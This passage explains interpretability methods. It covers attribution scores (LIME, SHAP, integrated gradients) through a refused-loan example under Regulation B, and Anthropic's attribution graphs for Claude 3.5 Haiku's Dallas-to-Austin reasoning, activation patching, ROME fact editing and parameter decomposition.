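| Clean | 60 | 1 | p² |

The least-squares fit gives both facts a coefficient of −p/(1 + p). This is −½ if all the variants count equally (p = 1), −⅓ if p = ½, and about −0.09 if p = 0.1. As p shrinks, the one approved variant counts for less, and the scores approach zero because no single substitution changes the decision. The user sets how quickly the weights fall off, so the same refusal can get large scores or scores near zero.

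### SHAP

SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a game among cooperating players. SHAP treats the facts about the applicant as the players.

The calculation starts with a value v(S) for every set S of facts. This is the model's average output when the facts in S have the applicant's values and the others take their values from a baseline, which may be one reference applicant or a whole population. If there are d facts and N is the set of all of them, the Shapley value of fact i is

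φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

To compute the formula, we can start from the baseline, replace its values with the applicant's one fact at a time, and record how much the output changes when we replace the value of fact i. We repeat this for every possible order of the facts and average the changes. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the facts in S are replaced before i.

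The baseline is an approved applicant with a clean record and an income of 60. The output is 1 for the baseline and 0 when the woman's record, her income or both are substituted. Whichever fact is substituted first lowers the output by 1, and the second then changes nothing. Shapley values average each fact's effect over the two orders, so her record and her income each score −½. The scores add up to −1, which is her output minus the baseline's. Shapley values share this completeness property with integrated gradients.

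Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v(S) for every set of facts, and the number of sets doubles with each additional fact. KernelSHAP, the usual approximation, samples some of the sets and fits a weighted linear formula, as LIME does. Its weights make the coefficients equal the Shapley values when the fit includes every set, whereas LIME's weights measure how closely each sample resembles the applicant.

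### The baseline

Each fact scores −½ when the baseline is an applicant whom the lender approved. When the baseline is a population in which the lender approves 30%, v(∅) is 0.3 and each fact scores −0.15. When the baseline is a population of refused applicants, both facts score 0, because the model gave the woman the same output as everyone in that population. Anyone who reports such scores has to say which baseline they used.

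Regulation B lets lenders choose how to identify the reasons they give for refusing a loan. For credit scoring systems, the CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable methods. Both select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average, but one uses the average among applicants at or slightly above the pass mark and the other uses the average among all applicants. Lenders may also use other methods that give substantially similar results.

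The choice can change the main reason. Suppose another lender awards points for record and income, adds them up and requires 80.

| | Record | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Average at the pass mark | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 40 | 70 |

Compared with people at the pass mark, the applicant falls 30 points short on her record and 10 on her income, so her record is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she falls 10 points short on her record and 20 on her income, which makes her income the main reason. Because her total is the sum of her points on each factor, these shortfalls are the factors' Shapley values for each comparison group, with the sign reversed. A notice would probably name both factors, but if there were 20, the comparison group could determine which four it names.

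The lender in the first example awards no points, so these methods don't fit its rule. Under a different part of the commentary, a lender that refuses an application because of a factor that triggers automatic denial must disclose that factor. Under this lender's rule, a default and an income below 40 each trigger a refusal, so the sensible reading is that the notice must name both.

Regulation B is stricter about how to fill in the facts outside S. The usual method takes them from the baseline and ignores correlations between facts. The conditional method, which gave body mass index a positive score in Chen and colleagues' example, instead averages the model's output over people who share the facts in S.

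Suppose a lender checks only whether income is at least 40. Half the population passes, and the people who pass are exactly those who own a home. An applicant with an income of 30 rents her home and is refused. The usual method assigns −½ to her income and 0 to renting. The conditional method assigns −¼ to each, because knowing that she rents is enough to predict the refusal. But a notice that listed renting as a reason would break the rule that reasons must relate only to factors the system scored.

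Like integrated gradients, the usual method has the drawback that it can run the model on inputs that never occur in this population, such as a homeowner with an income of 30.

### How much explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often methods give different explanations of the same prediction. They first interviewed data scientists about what counts as a disagreement, then turned the answers into measures. One measure is the share of top-ranked facts that two explanations have in common. Others compare the order of those facts and whether each counts for or against the outcome.

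Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, on models trained on four datasets about criminal defendants, borrowers, news articles and photographs. The methods often disagreed. Sarpong and Commey reported a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Krishna and colleagues also asked data scientists how they choose between conflicting explanations. The data scientists often relied on ad hoc rules of thumb.

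For a refused applicant, the most important measure is probably how many top-ranked facts two attribution methods share. If they share only two of their top four, half of the reasons on the applicant's refusal notice depend on which method the lender uses.

Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework in which eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, approximate the model near an input with a simpler one. The methods differ only in which neighbouring inputs they use and how they measure the error of the approximation. In the first lender's case, SHAP's −½ and LIME's −0.09 are each the correct result of that method's calculation. LIME's is closer to zero because LIME gives little weight to variants in which both facts change.

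### Same scores, opposite advice

Even with one method and a stated baseline, the scores aren't a guide to what the applicant should change. Suppose a second lender approves anyone with a clean record or an income of at least 40. It also refuses the woman, who has neither.

With the same approved baseline, replacing only one of its facts with hers leaves the second lender's output at 1, and replacing both lowers it to 0. The fact replaced second therefore gets the whole −1, and each fact's average over the two orders is again −½.

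| Lender requires | Shapley value of record | Shapley value of income | With a clean record only | With an income of 40 only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record and income | −½ | −½ | Refused | Refused | Approved |
| Clean record or income | −½ | −½ | Approved | Approved | Approved |

The Shapley values are the same for both lenders, but the first would approve her loan only if she made both changes, while the second would approve it if she made either one. She can't tell from the values which lender she is dealing with.

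*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves that this problem is general. The theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if, when one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, the first model's scores are the sums of the other two models' scores.

Suppose a procedure uses the scores to answer a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near the applicant, such as whether a somewhat higher income would raise the model's output for her. Any such procedure has two success rates: how often it is right when the answer is yes, and how often it is right when the answer is no. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the range of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, these rates can add up to no more than 1 in the worst case, which is no better than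 random guessing.

Complete and linear scores for a refused applicant also depend on the model's outputs for the baseline applicants, who may be nothing like her. If the model is flexible enough, someone can change those outputs until her scores come out as desired, without changing the outputs for people like her.

Sarpong and Commey's theorem covers only attribution methods whose scores must add up to a particular total, so it is narrower than their summary that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. LIME's scores have no required total, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. With p = ½, LIME tells the two lenders apart, giving each fact −⅓ at the first and −⅔ at the second. With p = 1, it gives each fact −½ at both, so whether it can tell them apart depends on how fast the weights fall off.

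The theorem is also about the worst case, and doesn't show how often the scores mislead in real lending. They don't mislead for the lender that adds up points, because closing a 30-point shortfall on the applicant's record raises her total by 30, whatever her income is. The scores can mislead when the effect of one fact depends on the others. Capturing those interactions is a main reason for using a neural network instead of a table of points.

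Studies that use attribution scores could respond to these results by reporting their assumptions, and Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for doing so. This would help with the disagreement between methods, since a reader could see that two explanations used different baselines. It wouldn't help the woman choose between the two lenders in the table, because their scores use the same baseline and method.

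Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model to find out. Here that takes three runs: one with a clean record, one with a higher income, and one with both. The number of possible runs grows quickly with the number of facts. An applicant described by 20 facts has 20 single changes, 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in all, even with only one size of change per fact. Attribution scores can help to decide which combinations to try first, but one still has to run the model to see whether they change the decision.

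### What she can do with the explanation

Shapley values against an approved baseline work well for giving reasons in this case. They identify both her record and her income, and a notice that named both would be accurate. Changing one fact at a time would have worked worse because neither change alone reverses the refusal. A lender relying on that test would conclude that it had no reason for refusing her.

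Input attribution can also help her contest the decision by showing which entries in her file are worth checking. Suppose the default belongs to somebody with a similar name. Correcting the mistake and running the model again would show whether it decided the outcome. Here the lender would still refuse because of her income, but the correction is worth making because an income of 40 would then be enough. If the notice had named only the default, she would have expected the correction to get her the loan.

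Advice about what to change should rest on a combination of changes that has been tested on the model. The EU court thought it might be appropriate to tell applicants how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to this. The lender can check a claim such as "With a clean record and an income of 40 you would have been approved", but the applicant may not be able to act on it. She can't delete a real default, and a better-paid job may shorten her time with her current employer, which another model might count against her. The lender may also have replaced its model by the time she reapplies. Even if the new facts get her approved, they don't make her any more likely to repay, just as changing the asthma entry in a patient's record doesn't change the patient's lungs.

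Input attribution can't show that the training data was biased. A model might have learned the threshold of 40 from accurate records of who repaid, or from the decisions of loan officers who distrusted people from poorer districts. If both sources produced the same rule, every applicant would get the same attribution scores either way, because the scores depend only on the trained model, the applicant and the baseline. Telling the two sources apart requires looking at the training data, or retraining without the suspect decisions.

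The scores also cannot establish that the lender treated a protected group unlawfully, and the evidence needed to show that depends on the law. A revision in April 2026 removed Regulation B's "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could be unlawful if it had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* quotes the new commentary, which prohibits neutral criteria only if they act as proxies for protected characteristics and the lender designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

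Claims based on effects remain possible for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, according to Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted its own standard for such claims about credit decisions. Several lawsuits also challenge the new federal rule. The National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts filed one on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

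For a claim of intentional discrimination, a large attribution score for an applicant's postcode would be useful evidence that the model relied on it, but wouldn't show why the lender included postcodes. A score of zero for race would prove even less, because the model may use proxies for race without receiving race as an input. Sarpong and Commey warn that somebody can manipulate a model to produce almost any attribution scores while barely changing its predictions, so a lender could use misleading scores to hide discrimination.

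A claim about effects concerns groups, so one applicant's scores can't establish it. Suppose 60 of every 100 applicants from one group have both a clean record and an income of at least 40, compared with 30 of every 100 from another. The lender then approves the first group at twice the rate of the second. But a refused applicant with a default and an income of 30 gets −½ for each fact, against the same approved baseline, whichever group she belongs to. Finding the disparity requires the lender's decisions on many applicants and each applicant's group. To judge whether the income threshold is justified, a court would also need evidence on how well it predicts repayment.

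## Which internal features led a language model from Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's smaller commercial models, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They asked whether the model had worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or had memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training data. These explanations differ in what the model computes between the prompt and the answer. Input attribution is unlikely to distinguish them, because "Dallas" and "capital" would probably get high scores in both cases.

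A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of activations at each token's position. Attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones, while multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. At the last position, the model computes a logit, or raw score, for every token that could come next.

### Activation patching

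Activation patching needs two prompts. The clean prompt here is the one about Dallas, and the altered prompt could be the same sentence with "Oakland", for which the right answer is Sacramento. The researcher runs the model on both and stores the activations. She then runs it on the Dallas prompt again, overwrites one activation h with its value h′ from the Oakland run, and lets the model recompute everything downstream. If m is a measure of the answer, such as the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento", the effect of the patch is

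m(clean run with h ← h′) − m(clean run).

Suppose m is 6 in the clean run and −5 in the altered run. If overwriting one activation lowers m from 6 to 2, its effect is −4, and the activation carries much of the information that distinguishes Dallas from Oakland. Activations that represent "this question is about a capital" would get scores near zero, because they are similar for both prompts. The altered prompt serves as the baseline, so finding those activations would require one that asks for something else, such as the governor of the state containing Dallas.

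One can also patch in the other direction, copying values from the clean run into the altered run, and the results can differ. If either of two routes through the model is enough to produce the right answer, breaking one in the clean run may change little, but restoring one in the altered run brings the answer back. If the answer needs both routes, breaking either one destroys it, and restoring only one doesn't help. The two lenders' rules differ in the same way, with a clean record and a sufficient income in place of the two routes.

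The main drawback of patching is the amount of computation, since every patch needs its own run. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations when it processes a prompt of 1,024 tokens (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*), so patching each one would take that many runs for a single pair of prompts.

### The gradient shortcut and its blind spots

Attribution patching estimates the same effects with a first-order approximation. Treat m as a function of the one activation h, with the clean prompt and all the weights held fixed. The patch changes h by h′ − h, so the linear term of the Taylor expansion around the clean value is

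effect ≈ (h′ − h) · ∂m/∂h.

One run on each prompt gives h and h′ for every activation, and one backward pass through the clean run gives all the gradients, so three passes replace billions. Kramár and colleagues then patch the activations with the largest estimates and discard those that turn out to have little effect. They miss any important activation whose estimate is near zero, and they found two common ways for this to happen.

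The first is saturated attention. In an attention layer, the later position computes a list of numbers called a query, and each earlier position computes a key. The dot product of a query and a key is a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its attention weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s measures how far its score exceeds those of the other positions. Suppose s is 6 in the clean run, giving a weight of 0.998, and altering the key lowers s to −2. The weight then falls by 0.88, to 0.12. But the curve is almost flat at s = 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.02.

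Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key. They use the gradient only for what comes after the weights, so the estimate includes the full fall of 0.88. Doing this for all queries and keys together adds less computation than two ordinary runs.

The other cause is cancellation between an activation's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9.5, so the true total is 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by just 5%, the estimated total is 0.025, a twentieth of the true value. The remedy, GradDrop, computes the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate is 10. In an 11-layer model the average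 would be about 1, which is too high but enough to get the activation onto the shortlist. GradDrop needs one extra backward pass for every layer.

Attribution patching with both repairs is called AtP*. In Kramár and colleagues' experiments, plain attribution patching found the important activations with less compute than every other fast method they tried, and AtP* improved on it. On one pair of prompts for the open model Pythia-12B, most of the improvement came from the attention fix. The evidence that GradDrop works by countering cancellation is mixed. Of the three activations it helped most, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so something else must have hidden it. Kramár and colleagues also propose patching random groups of the unverified activations to put a statistical limit on the effects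 still missed.

Even with better gradients, the estimates can be far off. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a small sample of activations, measure the errors in their gradient estimates, and shift the other estimates by the median error. This works because the errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. On Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the method's average error was 17% to 26% lower than that from spending the same time patching the activations with the largest estimates. Each component's error also tends to recur across factual prompts, so corrections learned from a few prompts removed 75% to 79% of the error in effects averaged over many.

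Zhang, Zheng and Wang caution that scoring each component accurately doesn't guarantee an accurate account of what the components do together. Likewise, ablating the small network's two inputs one at a time gave exact results but didn't reveal their joint effect.

### Building an attribution graph

Patching can locate the activations in which Dallas and Oakland differ, but it doesn't show what they represent. Single neurons are a poor guide, since most respond to many unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Lindsey and colleagues therefore worked with features, here meaning learned units that are rarely active and tend to represent one concept each.

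Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they obtained the features. They trained a second network, a transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers of the model. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had earlier explored transcoders that each imitate one layer. Anthropic's version is "cross-layer", which means that a feature computed at one layer can contribute to the imitation of that layer and all later ones. At layer ℓ the transcoder reads the model's activations xₗ and computes the features

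aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ),

where Eₗ is a matrix of trained weights and JumpReLU replaces every value below a threshold with zero. The imitation of the layer's MLP output yₗ is a sum over this layer and the earlier ones:

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ a₁ + D₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ aₗ.

The D's are also trained weights. Training penalises the error of the imitation and the activity of the features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and on average about 235 of them are active per token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is active.

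Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers gives a replacement model that imperfectly copies the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement for a small 18-layer model on prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The two models had the same most likely next token on 50% of these prompts.

To study one prompt, they bring the copy closer to the original in two ways. At each layer they add an error term, yₗ − ŷₗ, which corrects whatever the copy got wrong. They also freeze the attention weights, and the factors that rescale activations between layers, at their values from the original run. They call the result the local replacement model, and its output on that prompt is exactly the same as Haiku's. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

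With attention frozen, each feature's input is a weighted sum of earlier features, error terms and token values. The attribution graph draws these as nodes and connects them with edges. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t),

the activity of the source times the weight that links them. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the edge is 2. Setting the "Texas" feature to zero would lower the target's input by 2 through this direct link, so the edges are attributions with a baseline of zero.

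A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take absolute values and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence on the answer is the sum over all paths from it to the output. If A is now the matrix of rescaled edges, the sums over paths of every length are

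A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The pruned graph is still hard to read, so they group related features by hand into a diagram with a few labelled boxes.

### Replacing Texas with California

In the diagram for the Dallas prompt, the "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "say Austin". The diagram also contains a shortcut from Dallas to the answer that doesn't pass through Texas.

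The diagram describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the diagram by changing features in Haiku itself. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" and "say Austin" features became less active, but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and left the "Texas" features mostly unchanged. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

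They then built a graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a corresponding group of "California" features. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", so a model that had only memorised "Dallas, therefore Austin" should have kept answering "Austin". The swap is good evidence that Haiku has a step that goes from a state to its capital and can control the answer. It doesn't show how much of the original "Austin" came through Texas and how much came directly from "Dallas".

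The strength of the interventions makes their results hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues often have to set inhibited features to a negative multiple of their original activity, because setting them to zero changes the output too little. They also often activate inserted features well beyond their usual level. Interventions that strong might override a shortcut that supplied most of the answer in the ordinary run. They suspect they need this strength because their features capture each mechanism incompletely, but it would also be needed if two routes compensated for each other. Distinguishing these explanations would require at least three more runs at ordinary strengths: one without the Texas route, one without the shortcut, and one without either.

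The changes in the answer are stronger evidence than the changes in other features, because the researchers hold the MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers during an intervention, so some of the direct effects that the graph predicts are certain to appear. Lindsey and colleagues treat the model's output as the most important check. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not redraw the diagram to fit the results. However, Ameisen and colleagues typically try interventions at several layers and use the one with the largest effect.

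### How often the method works, and how faithful it is

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as successes from a biased sample, and write that even in these cases the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The Dallas result therefore shows that Haiku used two-step reasoning in this case, but not how often it does so.

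Some of the failures result from freezing attention. If a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this output to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". When Ameisen and colleagues asked what year World War II ended and gave three options, the graph connected the answer "B" to the token after "(B)" but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The Dallas graph has the same gap, since it includes information that attention moved between positions but doesn't explain why the model moved it.

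In other cases, error terms dominate. When a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

The graphs also show only active features, so they miss causes that involve a feature being inactive. In Haiku, features for familiar people and things switch off "can't answer" features, and the model may answer a question partly because those features are off. To find such causes, the researchers have to compare prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented Michael Batkin.

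Ameisen and colleagues also measured faithfulness more generally. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the actual model. They then made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The discrepancies grew quickly over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Links between nearby layers are therefore more trustworthy than long chains of links.

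The number of steps in a chain can also depend on the transcoder. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with single-layer transcoders had a path through seven "Copenhagen" features in a row, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at the first layer. This made the graph easier to read but hid a loop in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthened each other. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin could partly result from the same compression, because a cross-layer feature at an early layer can contribute directly to much later layers.

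In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues attribute the problem to the replacement model's design. The replacement model is wider than the original and uses different units, so it can represent computations that the original cannot, and it may learn a different structure that produces similar activations. Ameisen and colleagues agree that accurate imitation doesn't guarantee the same mechanism, so they rely on interventions.

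According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have together replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs. Anyone can build these graphs with *circuit-tracer*, an open software library, but only for models with available weights and trained transcoders. Anthropic has not published Haiku's weights, so outsiders can use the method on other models but can't repeat the Dallas experiment on Haiku.

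### Why a graph of influences can't compute the answer

Bushnaq and colleagues object that an attribution graph, even if every edge were accurate, would leave out the function by which one part of the model depends on another. The graph records only how strongly one part influenced another on one prompt, so one cannot compute the model's output from the graph alone. They contrast it with a computational graph, which includes the operations and could be run as a program. Their own paper splits a model's weights into components and draws attribution graphs between them, and they count the missing functions as a limitation of their results too.

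The small network with two inputs shows the difference. If we score its links by gradient times value at the input (1, 1), h1 contributes 3 to the output and h2 contributes 1. The input x1 contributes 1 to h2, and neither input contributes anything to h1, because h1 is at its cap. Someone using only these scores to predict the output at (0.3, 0.3) would leave h1 at 1, reduce h2 to 0.3 and get 3.3. The network's formulas, which are correct for every input, give 2.1.

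Anthropic's graphs avoid this mistake at the MLP layers, since a feature's input is a plain sum and the threshold is known. But the attention weights and error terms are copied from one run of Haiku. They would be different for the Oakland prompt, and the only way to get the new values is to run Haiku on it.

An arithmetic example from Ameisen and colleagues shows how an incomplete graph can lead to a wrong prediction. Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two kinds of route, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 6 plus 6 in the last place and an answer of 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which digit would change,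 but a full account of the computation should also have predicted that the digit would become 1.

Bushnaq and colleagues still consider attribution graphs useful as a basic picture of how information flows. That picture may be enough for the Dallas question, because whether the model used an intermediate "Texas" step depends on which parts influenced the answer, and the swap tested this directly. Predicting Haiku's answer for a city that nobody has tried also requires knowing the functions.

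### The weights and the training data

The Dallas experiments changed activations, not weights, so the swap that produced "Sacramento" lasted only for that run. To correct a capital permanently, an engineer would need to know which weights to edit. The layer where an activation patch works may not be the layer whose weights store the fact.

The graph also doesn't show that the same features play the same role in other prompts. Transcoders have weights between features that are the same for every prompt, which could in principle give a general map, but Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the strongest weights connect features that are never active together and so have no effect. When they collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all of them. Which "Texas" features appear in this run may therefore depend on the wording, and a prompt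 asking for the governor might activate different ones.

The graph also can't show whether Haiku learned that Austin is the capital of Texas from encyclopedia articles, school quizzes or news reports about the state legislature. As with the lender's income threshold, different training data could have led to the same weights, and therefore to the same graph.

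## Which weights hold a fact or close a bracket

In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published ROME (rank-one model editing), a method for changing a fact that a language model has learned. They used a form of activation patching to find where a model recalls facts, then edited the weights there. After one such edit, the model generated text as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

The patching step goes by the name of causal tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, which falls to 0.001 when random noise is added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The researcher runs the noisy prompt again and restores the clean activation at one token and layer. The tracing effect is

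p("Seattle" | noisy prompt, one activation restored) − p("Seattle" | noisy prompt).

Averaged over many facts, the effects in MLP layers are largest in the early and middle part of the model. ROME therefore edits layer 6 by default in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

The edit changes one weight matrix W in that layer's MLP to W + u vᵀ, where u and v are vectors. For an activation x, the matrix then outputs

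(W + u vᵀ) x = W x + (v · x) u.

In the added matrix u vᵀ, v determines which inputs the edit responds to, and u determines what it adds to the output. If v · x is near 1 when x represents the Eiffel Tower and near 0 for other subjects, the edit promotes "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower and has little effect on the others. The matrix u vᵀ has rank one, which explains the method's name.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

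The choice of layer 6 is based on tracing effects averaged over facts. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found that many had their largest effects in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts with a large tracing effect at that layer.

To test this, they paired each fact with a false answer, such as Sweden for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid, and applied ROME at nine layers. They measured success as the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest rise possible. An edit that raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

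The correlation between success and the tracing effect was close to zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success. The tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

One reason for caution is that the edits nearly always worked. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues partly met this objection by adding three editing methods and four tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, which left much more for tracing to explain, but the tracing effect never accounted for more than another 3.2%.

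Causal tracing was most informative when the task was to make the model answer a noisy prompt correctly, the same kind of prompt that tracing uses. Even then, ignoring the tracing results and always editing an early or middle layer would have worked better. These results cover simple one-sentence facts in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

The small network with two inputs shows that the best place to edit can differ from the place that contributes most. For the input (1, 1), h1 supplies 3 of the output of 4 and h2 supplies 1, so patching would identify h1 as the larger contributor. An engineer who wants the output to be 6 could raise either θ1 from 3 to 5 or θ2 from 1 to 3. If the output for (0, 1) should stay at 3, the second edit is better, because h2 is zero for that input. The first edit would raise that output to 5.

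Causal tracing tests which activations carry the answer in one run while the weights stay fixed, whereas editing changes the weights to produce a different answer. In a language model, each layer adds its result to a running total that later layers take as input, so Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what five or ten others have added. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They didn't test this hypothesis and note that it would be surprising if true, since swapping the layers of such a model badly damages its performance.

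A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model kept the original fact in the edited weights. This problem isn't limited to ROME, since Hase and colleagues list a dozen studies that checked a supposed location by intervening there. Saying that weights "hold" a fact may mean that the model uses them to recall it, or only that changing them would change the answer. The word is just as ambiguous in disputes over memorised song lyrics.

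Tracing did help with choosing which token's activation to target. It highlighted the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average there than at other tokens.

### Why single weights are poor units

ROME adds something new to a large matrix without identifying what the matrix already does. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to split a network's existing weights into parts that do separate jobs. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) because neurons, attention heads and layers don't correspond neatly to separate jobs. A neuron-by-neuron description would be accurate but needlessly long.

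Individual weights don't correspond to separate jobs either. Take the matrix

W = [[3, −1], [−1, 3]] = [[1, 1], [1, 1]] + [[2, −2], [−2, 2]],

and call the two matrices on the right P and Q. The input (1, 1) gives the output (2, 2), all of which comes from P, because Q turns (1, 1) into (0, 0). The input (1, −1) gives (4, −4), all of which comes from Q. W therefore does two separate jobs, but all four of its weights take part in both. Setting the top-left weight to zero changes the outputs to (−1, 2) and (1, −4). Removing Q changes only the second output.

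P and Q each have rank one, like a ROME edit. In a real network, one job may also involve several matrices. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact might be scattered over many neurons in several layers, but together they would still form one vector in parameter space, which has one dimension for every weight in the network.

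Single weights may be better units of analysis in networks trained to keep most of their weights at zero, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) argues. Most language models aren't trained that way.

### What a good decomposition requires

There are endless ways to write a matrix as a sum, so the method needs rules for choosing one. In its current form it has four:

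1. The components add up to the network's actual weights.
2. Only a few components are needed for any one input.
3. For that input, the others can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

P and Q meet these requirements. For the input (1, 1), removing any fraction of Q leaves the output at (2, 2).

The third requirement rules out components that only look unnecessary. Suppose someone splits W into P, K and Q − K, where K = [[5, 0], [0, 0]]. The three parts add up to W. For the input (1, 1), removing K and Q − K together leaves the correct output, which suggests that neither matters. But removing Q − K alone gives the wrong output, (7, 2). K is arbitrary and has nothing to do with how W works, but removing all the supposedly unneeded parts at once doesn't reveal this.

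Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme version. A decomposition could contain one made-up component for each training text, which reproduces the network's output on that text alone, plus one more component that makes them all sum to the network's weights. This is just a lookup table, but it passes perfectly if the only test is to keep the current text's component and remove all the others. It fails if the test removes the others in arbitrary combinations, because the ones that remain interfere.

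The stricter test also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of components accounts for one input and another set accounts for a second, a network made from both sets should still give the right output for each input.

### From gradients to an adversary

In the first version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, each component is a vector with one entry for each of the network's weights. For each training input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, then runs the network with only the highest-scoring ones. It adjusts the components so that this run matches the original output. Further penalties make the components add up to the real weights and keep them simple. Braun and colleagues tried the method on three toy networks with known mechanisms, and it recovered those mechanisms with small errors.

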